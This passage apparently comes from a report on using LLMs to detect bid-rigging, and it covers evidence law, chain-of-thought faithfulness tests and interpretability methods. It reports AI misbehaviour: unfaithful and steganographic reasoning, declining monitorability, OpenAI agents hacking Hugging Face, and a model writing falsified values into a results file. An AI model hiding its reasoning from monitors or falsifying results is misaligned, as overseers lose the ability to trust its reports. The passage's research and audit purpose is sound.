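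Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to the output itself. The version released for public comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. Many commentators thought the term was too broad. Some also thought a rule was not yet needed, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts.

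The evidence rules committee narrowed its draft rule to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the new draft, the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert, and a judge could accept other proof of reliability only in exceptional circumstances.

Rule 707 is not in force, so judges have only the existing rules. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action on it and to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting. The Standing Committee, which oversees the rules, also declined to act in June and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years.

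The draft note that accompanies the rule is still the clearest official statement on AI output when nobody can explain how the system reached it. The note advises judges to find in most cases that the reliability of such output has not been established. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and by presenting validation studies with a low error rate. The committee thus treats good test results as an alternative to an explanation for showing reliability. This makes the lack of an explanation a weaker objection to evidence, though the accused firms still cannot learn from a low error rate why the system linked their bids.

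The studies would have to involve circumstances similar to those of the case. Judges would also consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, what records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. An office with the records and test sets described earlier could answer most of these questions.

A low error rate can also mislead a jury. Suppose tests show that the system wrongly links 1% of pairs of bids by different authors and correctly links 90% of pairs by the same author. An authority runs it on 20,000 pairs, of which 100 really share an author. The system links 90 of those pairs and 199 others, so only 31% of its matches are right. A juror who hears "1% error rate" could easily think the firms are 99% likely to be guilty. The judge needs to know how many pairs the authority searched to find the one in evidence. Furman's committee also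 worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, and it suggests telling jurors not to assume that an output is reliable because a machine produced it.

### The English presumption about computers

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had worked properly or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section, and the presumption replaced it.

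According to the Ministry of Justice, the prosecution has to prove that the software worked correctly if the accused can show that it may not have. Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that this threshold is low in principle. It was much higher in practice for the sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls in its Horizon accounting system. Hundreds were convicted even though the software was faulty, because the Post Office had the information about the faults and the accused did not.

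In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished it. Courts would instead have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it after discussions with the minister, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, had the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements abroad, such as formal test protocols for systems in Germany.

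The presumption still appears to be in force. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. Even a change to these rules would not apply to civil cases, such as a firm's appeal against a competition fine.

The presumption that a computer was working properly fits LLMs badly, because an LLM can work exactly as its developers intended and still write a false sentence about a contract. A court could presume that the software ran without a fault and still have no reason to believe that one person wrote the three bids. Some judges may miss this distinction, as the peers who wanted to abolish the presumption fear. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how an accused person could make their case without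 proper access to the system behind the evidence. For an LLM, proper access would include at least the logs and error rates described earlier, which the accusing authority would normally hold.

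## Whether the model's stated reasoning explains its output

An official who has to explain why a system raised an alert may find an explanation already in the file, because many LLMs produce stated reasoning, which is text that sets out their steps before or after the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought when it comes before the answer, as it does in reasoning models. For the town's road repair, it might read: "The specification requires an asphalt plant within 30 kilometres. Few firms can meet this condition. It may therefore restrict competition."

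It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The model wrote these steps.
2. The steps lead to the alert.
3. The steps therefore explain why the system raised the alert.

The conclusion follows only if the written steps caused the alert. If the system would have raised the same alert without them, they do not explain it. The steps must also include everything that influenced the alert. Suppose the winning firm's name made the model more likely to write about a fault, and it then described the asphalt clause as the fault. The steps would have caused the alert, but they would still mislead the town because they left out the name.

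### How written steps relate to the answer

Each reasoning step the model writes before its answer becomes part of its input and can change the answer. But the tender file is also in the input, so the model may produce an alert from the file without relying on those steps. Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it, though they may still describe the cause correctly.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The first is post-hoc rationalisation, where the input determines the answer before the model writes its justification. In the second, the model needs to generate the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation it performs while generating them. The third is steganography, where the text carries hidden information, for example in the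 choice between two synonyms.

No single test detects all three ways a model's stated reasoning can fail to explain its output. Planting a hint can reveal rationalisation, and cutting or altering the reasoning steps shows whether the answer depends on their content. To look for steganography, testers reword the steps without changing their meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that a reader could not see.

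### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint toward one option, such as a note that an expert prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. The test measures the acknowledgement rate, which is the share of switched answers where the hint appears in the stated reasoning as an influence on the answer.

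Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an authority supposedly favoured, or example questions whose correct options followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features changed the models' answers but that the explanations never mentioned them. Those models predate today's reasoning models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

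In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. In a related experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

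Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, using 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. An office therefore cannot assume that a rate measured on another model applies to its own.

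The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which suggest the answer the user favours, only 53.9% of the time. An auditor who types "I suspect this tender was rigged, please check it" gives the model such a hint. If the system then raises an alert, its reasoning may list faults in the tender without mentioning her suspicion. Testers can check whether the suspicion influenced the alert by running the same files with a neutral question.

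These rates are approximate, even when reported to a decimal place. Some answers would have switched without any hint, because outputs vary between runs. Suppose 100 answers switch, 20 of them by chance, and the model acknowledges the hint in 60 of the other 80. Its measured rate is 60%, but its rate among the answers that the hint changed is 75%. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint also requires judgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two classifiers fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

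Hint tests may also become less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted cues change newer models' answers less often, which leaves few switched answers to examine. A model whose answer doesn't change after a crude hint could still be affected by a subtler influence, such as a company's reputation.

### Cutting and editing the steps

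A tester can change the steps to find out whether the answer depends on them. She replaces "few firms" with "dozens of firms" in the text about the asphalt plant, puts the edited text back into the model's input and lets the model finish. If the alert disappears, it depended on that step. She can also cut the text off after the first sentence and ask for an immediate answer. If the alert is the same, the later sentences were not necessary.

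In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. Young reports that the answers depended on the written steps much more on some tasks than on others. Because faithfulness varies by task, an office needs to test each task separately.

Written steps are easiest to trust on tasks that a model cannot do without them. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Suppose a model adds up 30 invoices to check whether a town split one purchase to avoid a tender. If a tester changes a running total from €86,000 to €68,000 and the final total falls by €18,000, the model was using the written figure. If the final total stays the same, the model may have ignored the written figure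 or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

When a task requires written steps, the steps are also harder to fake without getting the answer wrong. Emmons and colleagues, whose work Davies and Bearman cite, found that models struggle to evade a monitor in such tasks. This is a good reason to keep a record of the model's reasoning in long calculations and complicated comparisons.

Labelling a single clause is a short task, so the model may not need to write out its reasoning. An office can check by running its frozen test set twice, asking for the label alone in one run and for reasoning before the label in the other. If 390 of 400 labels match, the reasoning made little difference to the results. It may still be a good legal argument, but the office has little reason to think it caused the labels.

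The boundary between the two kinds of task is also moving. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks where it must answer immediately with a number. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. An office that showed last year that its model needed the running totals would have to repeat the test on a new model.

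### Swapping the bidder's name

Hint tests mostly use exam questions, but an integrity body can run a similar experiment on its own files, with the bidder's name as the hint. In the hypothetical test on the town's file, the tester would compare the explanations as well as the alerts.

| Version of the file | Alerts in 20 runs | Alerts whose reasoning cites the asphalt clause | Alerts whose reasoning cites the firm's identity |
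|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Asphalt clause deleted | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm's name replaced | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The explanations changed with the clause, but about 15 of the 18 alerts depended on the name, and none of the explanations mentioned this.

The tester has to remove every trace of the firm, including its address, registration number and directors, or the model may still recognise it. The invented name could also affect the result, for example if it looks like a placeholder and makes the file resemble a blank template. She should therefore try several replacement names, including those of real firms with ordinary reputations, and put the original firm's name into other firms' files. She should run each version several times.

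She would learn more by testing many files. She could take 100 tenders with a restrictive clause and 100 without one, and run each through the model twice, once with an ordinary firm's name and once with this firm's name.

| | Alerts with an ordinary name | Alerts with this firm's name |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tenders with a restrictive clause | 70 | 90 |
| 100 tenders without one | 10 | 60 |

The system would have flagged most of the tenders with a restrictive clause under either firm name, so an explanation that cites the clause is largely right. For tenders without such a clause, at least 50 of the 60 alerts depend on the firm's name, and the explanation has to cite some other reason. If the tester had used only tenders with restrictive clauses, she would have seen only the smaller effect of the name and overestimated how faithful the explanations are.

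A firm's name can be a valid reason for an alert, for instance if the firm is on a list of excluded suppliers. The explanation should then cite the list, and the alert should disappear when the tester removes the firm from it.

Mayne and colleagues found a comparable case when they gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma about a car. When staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, the model stayed on course and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although avoiding active measures would have meant staying on course both times. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar answers. The experiment used only one output per question, so chance may have contributed to these results.

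When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. They concluded that the models mostly had trouble putting the relevant considerations into words. An office should therefore test for more than hidden prejudice, by also varying the contract value, the deadline and other ordinary facts and checking whether the explanations still match the outputs.

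### Predicting answers to new cases

A good explanation should also help a reader predict what the system will do next. If the 30-kilometre limit caused the alert, the system should stop raising it when the limit becomes 100 kilometres and keep raising it when only the firm's name changes. The tester shows people or a second LLM the original file and the alert, and asks them to predict the system's output on slightly different files. She then repeats the exercise with the explanation included.

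Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as

NSG = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, which is evidence against dismissing stated reasoning altogether. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model (7.7% for GPT-5.2), the explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer.

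The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the substitutes delivered between 88% and 95% of the original gain across the five model families. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Most of the gain therefore did not come from any special knowledge the models had of themselves. A sensible account of the case often helps a reader guess the next answer, regardless of who wrote it. The remaining difference of 2 to 4 percentage points suggests that a model's explanation also contains some information specific to that model.

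*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and LLM judges predict a model's behavior. The study used older models, including GPT-4, and yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Chains of thought raised a weaker LLM judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, and explanations written after the answer raised it by almost 32. For a stronger judge, both gains were about 15 points. Explanations written after the answer cannot have caused it, yet they helped about as much as chains of thought, so success on a prediction test does not show that a chain of thought caused the answer.

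The result also depends on which facts the tester changes. An explanation that cites the asphalt clause may score well if the new files differ only in their distance limits, and badly if they differ in the firms' names. An office should choose changes that reflect the complaints it expects from suppliers.

### How far developers rely on stated reasoning

AI developers mostly read stated reasoning to catch models that misbehave, which requires the misbehaviour to be monitorable. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as monitorable if someone reading the model's text can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline would on new cases. A behaviour can be monitorable even when the stated reasoning is incomplete. For example, a text that omits most of what produced an alert may still reveal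 that the model guessed a date.

A common score for a monitor is its recall multiplied by its specificity. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Checking a model's stated reasoning depends as much on the reviewer's skill as on the text. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge another model's security analyses of program code, with the correct answers provided. For the first model they studied, the jury's verdicts were fully right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of a software flaw that human experts rejected as technically impossible. The models studied were fairly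 small, but an audit office that uses a second LLM to review the first one's legal reasoning should expect a similar risk.

In another of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified which answers a planted hint had changed. A rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success did not show that the reasoning text had helped.

Developers nevertheless rely heavily on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's work with tools, including its chains of thought, both internally and for customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

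Reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a weaker safeguard. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, and Astra also left its reasoning empty or nearly empty more often. On several evaluations, the gap between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length from both models. An office using Astra might therefore get more informative text from a setting that produces longer reasoning.

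On some evaluations the problem remained even then. In one set of health questions, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification, much like an alert that depends on a firm's name but cites an asphalt clause. Astra's final answers did mention the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though its chain of thought had become less revealing.

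Astra also follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does, at 60.9% against 16.1% among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This shows that a correct answer can come with reasoning that has nothing to do with it, though it does not show that the model disguises its reasoning in ordinary use.

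OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and adds that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The first point should give an audit office little reassurance, because the tests with planted influences also showed a decline, even though they included no instruction to evade anything. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

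Other developers report milder versions of the trend. Google DeepMind has called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has repeatedly found some unfaithful reasoning when auditing its Claude models, but less in the more powerful ones. The figures are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that all developers should publish, including scores for faithfulness and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss. They found that none of the three companies reports all five.

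*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to reason more briefly does not always make their stated reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. Brevity alone is therefore not proof that the reasoning has become less informative.

### When the file contains only a summary

Many commercial providers show customers a summary of the chain of thought rather than the full text, and the model's final answer may contain another explanation. Davies and Bearman explain that developers withhold the full reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

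An agency's file may contain any of three texts: the raw chain of thought, the provider's summary of it, or the explanation in the answer. Li and colleagues warn against treating them as interchangeable. They argue that a summary can drop hesitation, abandoned ideas and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they did not measure how often this happens.

In a made-up example, the raw text on the road repair includes a mention that the winning firm was once in the news over a bribery case, a question about whether the 30-kilometre limit is normal for hot asphalt, and a decision to flag the tender "to be safe". The summary reads, "The 30-kilometre requirement may restrict competition." The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the firm's reputation and the doubt about the limit, both of which a lawyer for the town would want to know about.

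In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers from the same runs. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list influences. Either way, an agency that keeps only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

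The agency should label each text in its file as raw reasoning, a summary or a final explanation. Results from tests on raw reasoning may not hold for a summary, so the agency should test the kind of text it keeps. If it runs an open model on its own servers, it can store the raw reasoning. It then needs rules on access, because that text may contain unfounded suspicions about named people.

An agency that depends on a vendor can try to negotiate access to the model's raw reasoning in advance. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give this reasoning to qualified outsiders, including governments. Several developers have already given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. A contract could require the vendor to keep the raw text for disputed cases and show it to a court's expert in confidence. Without access, the agency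 can still replace names, delete clauses and compare alerts, because those tests need only the system's outputs.

### What an official can say to an auditor or a judge

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should say which text they examined and mark each step in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. An official can do the same when she describes an alert.

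| Statement | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| "The system produced this text with the alert" | The logs |
| "The clause restricts competition" | The clause, the law and her own analysis of the facts |
| "The alert depended on the clause" | Repeated runs with and without the clause |
| "The firm's name had little effect on the alert" | Repeated runs with other names, and the margin of error |
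| "The system flagged the tender for the reasons it gave" | Tests of those reasons and of other likely influences |
| "The reasoning does not mention the firm, so the firm's name played no part" | This does not follow from the text |

The stated reasoning by itself supports only the first statement, though it may suggest an argument for the second.

The fourth statement needs a number. If the system raises an alert in 180 of 200 runs with the firm's name and in 176 of 200 with another name, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The official can say that any increase due to the name is probably no more than about 8 points in this file, but not that the name had no effect. She would need to test more files before saying anything about the system as a whole.

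If a judge asks why the system picked a particular firm, reading out the model's chain of thought would be a poor answer, and a summary of it would be worse. Where EU law entitles a person to learn the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision, this text is not enough on its own because it may not describe them. If the agency has tested how changes to the file affect the alert, the official can report which changes made it disappear. Otherwise, she should say that the agency has the model's stated reasons but does not know whether they produced the alert.

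## What can be learned from inside the model

An LLM's written reasons may leave out what produced its output, so researchers have also looked for the causes directly. Some methods score how much each word of the input contributed to the output. Others examine the numbers that the model computes between reading a file and raising an alert. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

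### Scoring the words of a contract clause

In a made-up example, a tender includes the sentence "Only local firms with their own asphalt plant within 30 kilometres may bid," and a system scores it 0.90 for restrictiveness. A tester blanks out "local", "own" and "within 30 kilometres" in every combination and records the eight scores. The score is 0.10 with all three phrases blanked out. Keeping "own" adds 0.20. Keeping either location phrase adds 0.60, but keeping both adds no more than that.

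The simplest method deletes one phrase at a time. Deleting either "local" or the distance limit changes nothing, because the other remains, so only "own" gets any credit.

SHAP, a method based on game theory, adds the phrases one by one in every possible order and averages how much each raises the score. "Local" comes before the distance limit in half of the orders, where it adds 0.60. In the other half it adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.30. The starting score and the contributions always add up to the full score, here 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.90.

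LIME fits a weighted sum of the phrases to the scores of the altered sentences, giving more weight to sentences closer to the original. If each deleted phrase halves a sentence's weight, all three phrases get a coefficient of 0.20.

Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. A smooth formula that matches all eight scores is 0.10 + 0.20O + 0.60(L + K − LK), where O, L and K stand for "own", "local" and the distance limit, and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The slope for "local" is 0.60(1 − K), which is zero when the distance limit is present.

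| Phrase | Deletion or gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "local" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "own" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "within 30 kilometres" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Depending on the method, the same eight scores therefore make "own" the only phrase that matters, one of three equal phrases, or the least important of the three. None of these results is wrong. Deletion shows what would happen if the town struck out one phrase, while SHAP divides the whole score among the phrases. If the town's lawyer asks whether the alert would have disappeared without the word "local", deletion gives the right answer and SHAP's 0.30 is misleading.

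A good fidelity score can hide this problem. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Machine Learning Explainability* (Vassiliades, Polatidis and colleagues, 2025), a study of models for tabular data, measures the fidelity of SHAP by the average squared difference between a model's output and the sum of the contributions. That difference is zero for the asphalt sentence. But a reader who subtracted the 0.30 for "local" would predict a score of 0.60 for the shortened sentence, while the system gives it 0.90.

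Real clauses are harder to test. A forty-word clause has about a trillion combinations of kept and blanked words (2⁴⁰), so the software has to sample them, and another sample may give slightly different contributions. Blanking out words also produces sentences unlike any in a real tender, and the system may react to the gaps.

Even a stable score for a word does not give a reason for the system's output. A highlight on "within 30 kilometres" shows that the phrase raised the system's score, but it doesn't include the rule that requirements must be proportionate or the number of plants in the region. The same highlight would appear if the system treated any distance in a tender as suspicious. The tester can check this by changing the limit to 300 kilometres and seeing whether the system's score falls. A highlight on the winning firm's name would be more useful to her because the name can't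 support a legal argument, so the highlight would point to a fault in the system.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one fact from the activations.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system represents the bad reputation of some firms. She records the system's activations on 1,000 files, half of them about firms that have been in the news over bribery, and trains a probe, here a logistic regression, to tell the two halves apart from the activations. If the probe sorts new files correctly 95% of the time, the activations contain information about reputation, but the system may not use it when it raises alerts. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers have to be careful about what they conclude from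 the mere presence of information in a network.

To test whether the system uses the firm's reputation, she removes that information from the model's activations. She replaces each activation h with h − (w·h/|w|²)w, which deletes the part that the probe reads, and lets the model finish. If the number of alerts in 20 runs falls from 18 to 4, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the system was probably using the firm's reputation. The fall measures how much reputation influenced the result on this file. The probe's 95% score measures only how easily a classifier can read the information, not how much of the system's behaviour reputation explains.

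A probe finds only what the tester thought of looking for, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for concepts without a predefined list. Individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. An SAE therefore learns a large set of directions d and approximates each activation h as b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the a's equal to zero. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by reading texts in which it is active, so one feature might get the label "deadlines" and another "bribery". They check a label by switching the feature off or turning it up and watching the output.

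Researchers can also put the SAE's rewritten activations back into the model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The result depends on how the SAE was set up, so there is no single figure for the share of a model's behaviour that SAEs account for. An SAE that is allowed to use more features at once reproduces the model better, but its features are harder to read.

Results with SAEs have been mixed. Barez and colleagues list several failures, including features that never become active, duplicates, single concepts that split into several features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Because of this last failure, two experts in a dispute could analyse the same model and present different lists of concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes across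 many datasets and found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes. An office that already knows which concept it wants to check for, such as a firm's reputation, should probably start with an ordinary probe.

### Attribution graphs

Unlike probes and SAEs, Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are meant to show how one concept leads to another inside the model, one output token at a time.

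In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each token separately, using features that people can label. For a particular prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and represent these effects as a graph. They include whatever the replacement fails to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Finally, they remove the weakest connections.

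The result covers only part of what the model does. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement alone chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. Removing the weakest connections cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The method also does not explain why the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, drew on one passage and not another. A graph of the town's alert could show that information moved from the asphalt clause to the word "restrictive", but not why the model picked out that clause.

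Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between the question and the answer, and also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Such interventions are the best evidence that a graph describes the original model and not just the replacement.

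Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In one of the successes, the model gave a false description of its own computation. The researchers asked it for 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, and another established that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn this method at school, and nothing in the text would have made a reader doubt the explanation. An auditor can check a sum without relying on the explanation, but she has no equally simple way to check the label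 "restrictive".

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important computation, so finding nothing wrong in a graph is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong with the system. If a graph of the town's alert contained no feature for the winning firm, the firm's name could still have caused the alert through an error node or the attention mechanism.

The graphs are also slow to read. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand one, not counting any checks. At an hour and a half each, the 5,850 alerts in the earlier screening example would take 8,775 hours, and at Anthropic's success rate about 4,400 of the alerts would remain unexplained. An office could use graphs only for a few disputed files.

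People outside Anthropic can build the graphs too. *circuit-tracer* is an open tool that computes them and tests them by intervention, if someone has already trained replacement features for the model. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that groups and labels the features with little human help. On two questions about capital cities, both far shorter than a tender file, the method's simplified graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53. This means that roughly half of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through labelled features and the rest through unexplained error.

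Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely next tokens. If researchers could interpret that part, a partial account might be enough to explain why a system chose "restrictive" over "harmless".

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method whose output is quicker to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

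For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activation alters the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary with softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where h is the activation, norm rescales Jh, and W and the softmax are the model's own last steps for computing token probabilities. The analyst reads the highest-scoring tokens.

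Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model was writing falsified values into a results file.

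An office could use such a readout to decide what to test. If "scandal" appeared whenever the model processed the road builder's name, the tester would have good reason to try other names in the file.

The patterns that the lens finds account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When Anthropic removed them, Claude still extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model. The lens may therefore show little of how a system extracts a contract price and more of how it compares several clauses. It is unclear how much the lens would show of how a system labels a single clause.

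*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports a replication of the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested three open models by removing the direction that the lens identified for the concept a question was about. The answer stayed the same in 61% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, but removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed it. The directions for the relevant concepts therefore affected some of the answers. In one of the models, later steps could rebuild what the researchers had removed, so removing a single direction can understate how much a concept matters.

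A word's absence from the list is also weak evidence that the concept did not influence an alert. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours features whose effects stay strong and consistent through the layers, so it could miss others that influence the alert. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which would exclude "conflict of interest".

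### Who can use these methods

Deletion tests, SHAP and LIME need only a system's outputs, so the customer of a closed service can run them if it can afford the queries. Gradients, probes, SAEs, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens need the model's parameters, or weights. An agency has these if it runs an open model on its own computers, but not if it sends files to a vendor's service, and the vendor is unlikely to hand them over. Bulgaria's audit office is better placed to get them because its ODIS system runs on a model from its own development partner.

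An agency that uses a closed model can't rely on tests of an open one instead, because the two may raise the same alert for different reasons. The vendor could run the tests itself or let an independent expert run them in confidence, but the agency would then depend on the vendor's or expert's report.

Access to the weights would be a weak reason to choose an open model that was clearly less accurate. Suppose a closed model has a recall of 90% and an open one 85%, with the same specificity. The open model would miss 50 more of every 1,000 true cases. At €50,000 per missed case, as in the earlier example, those misses would cost €2.5 million. In return, the office would get methods that may explain only some of the alerts it examines.

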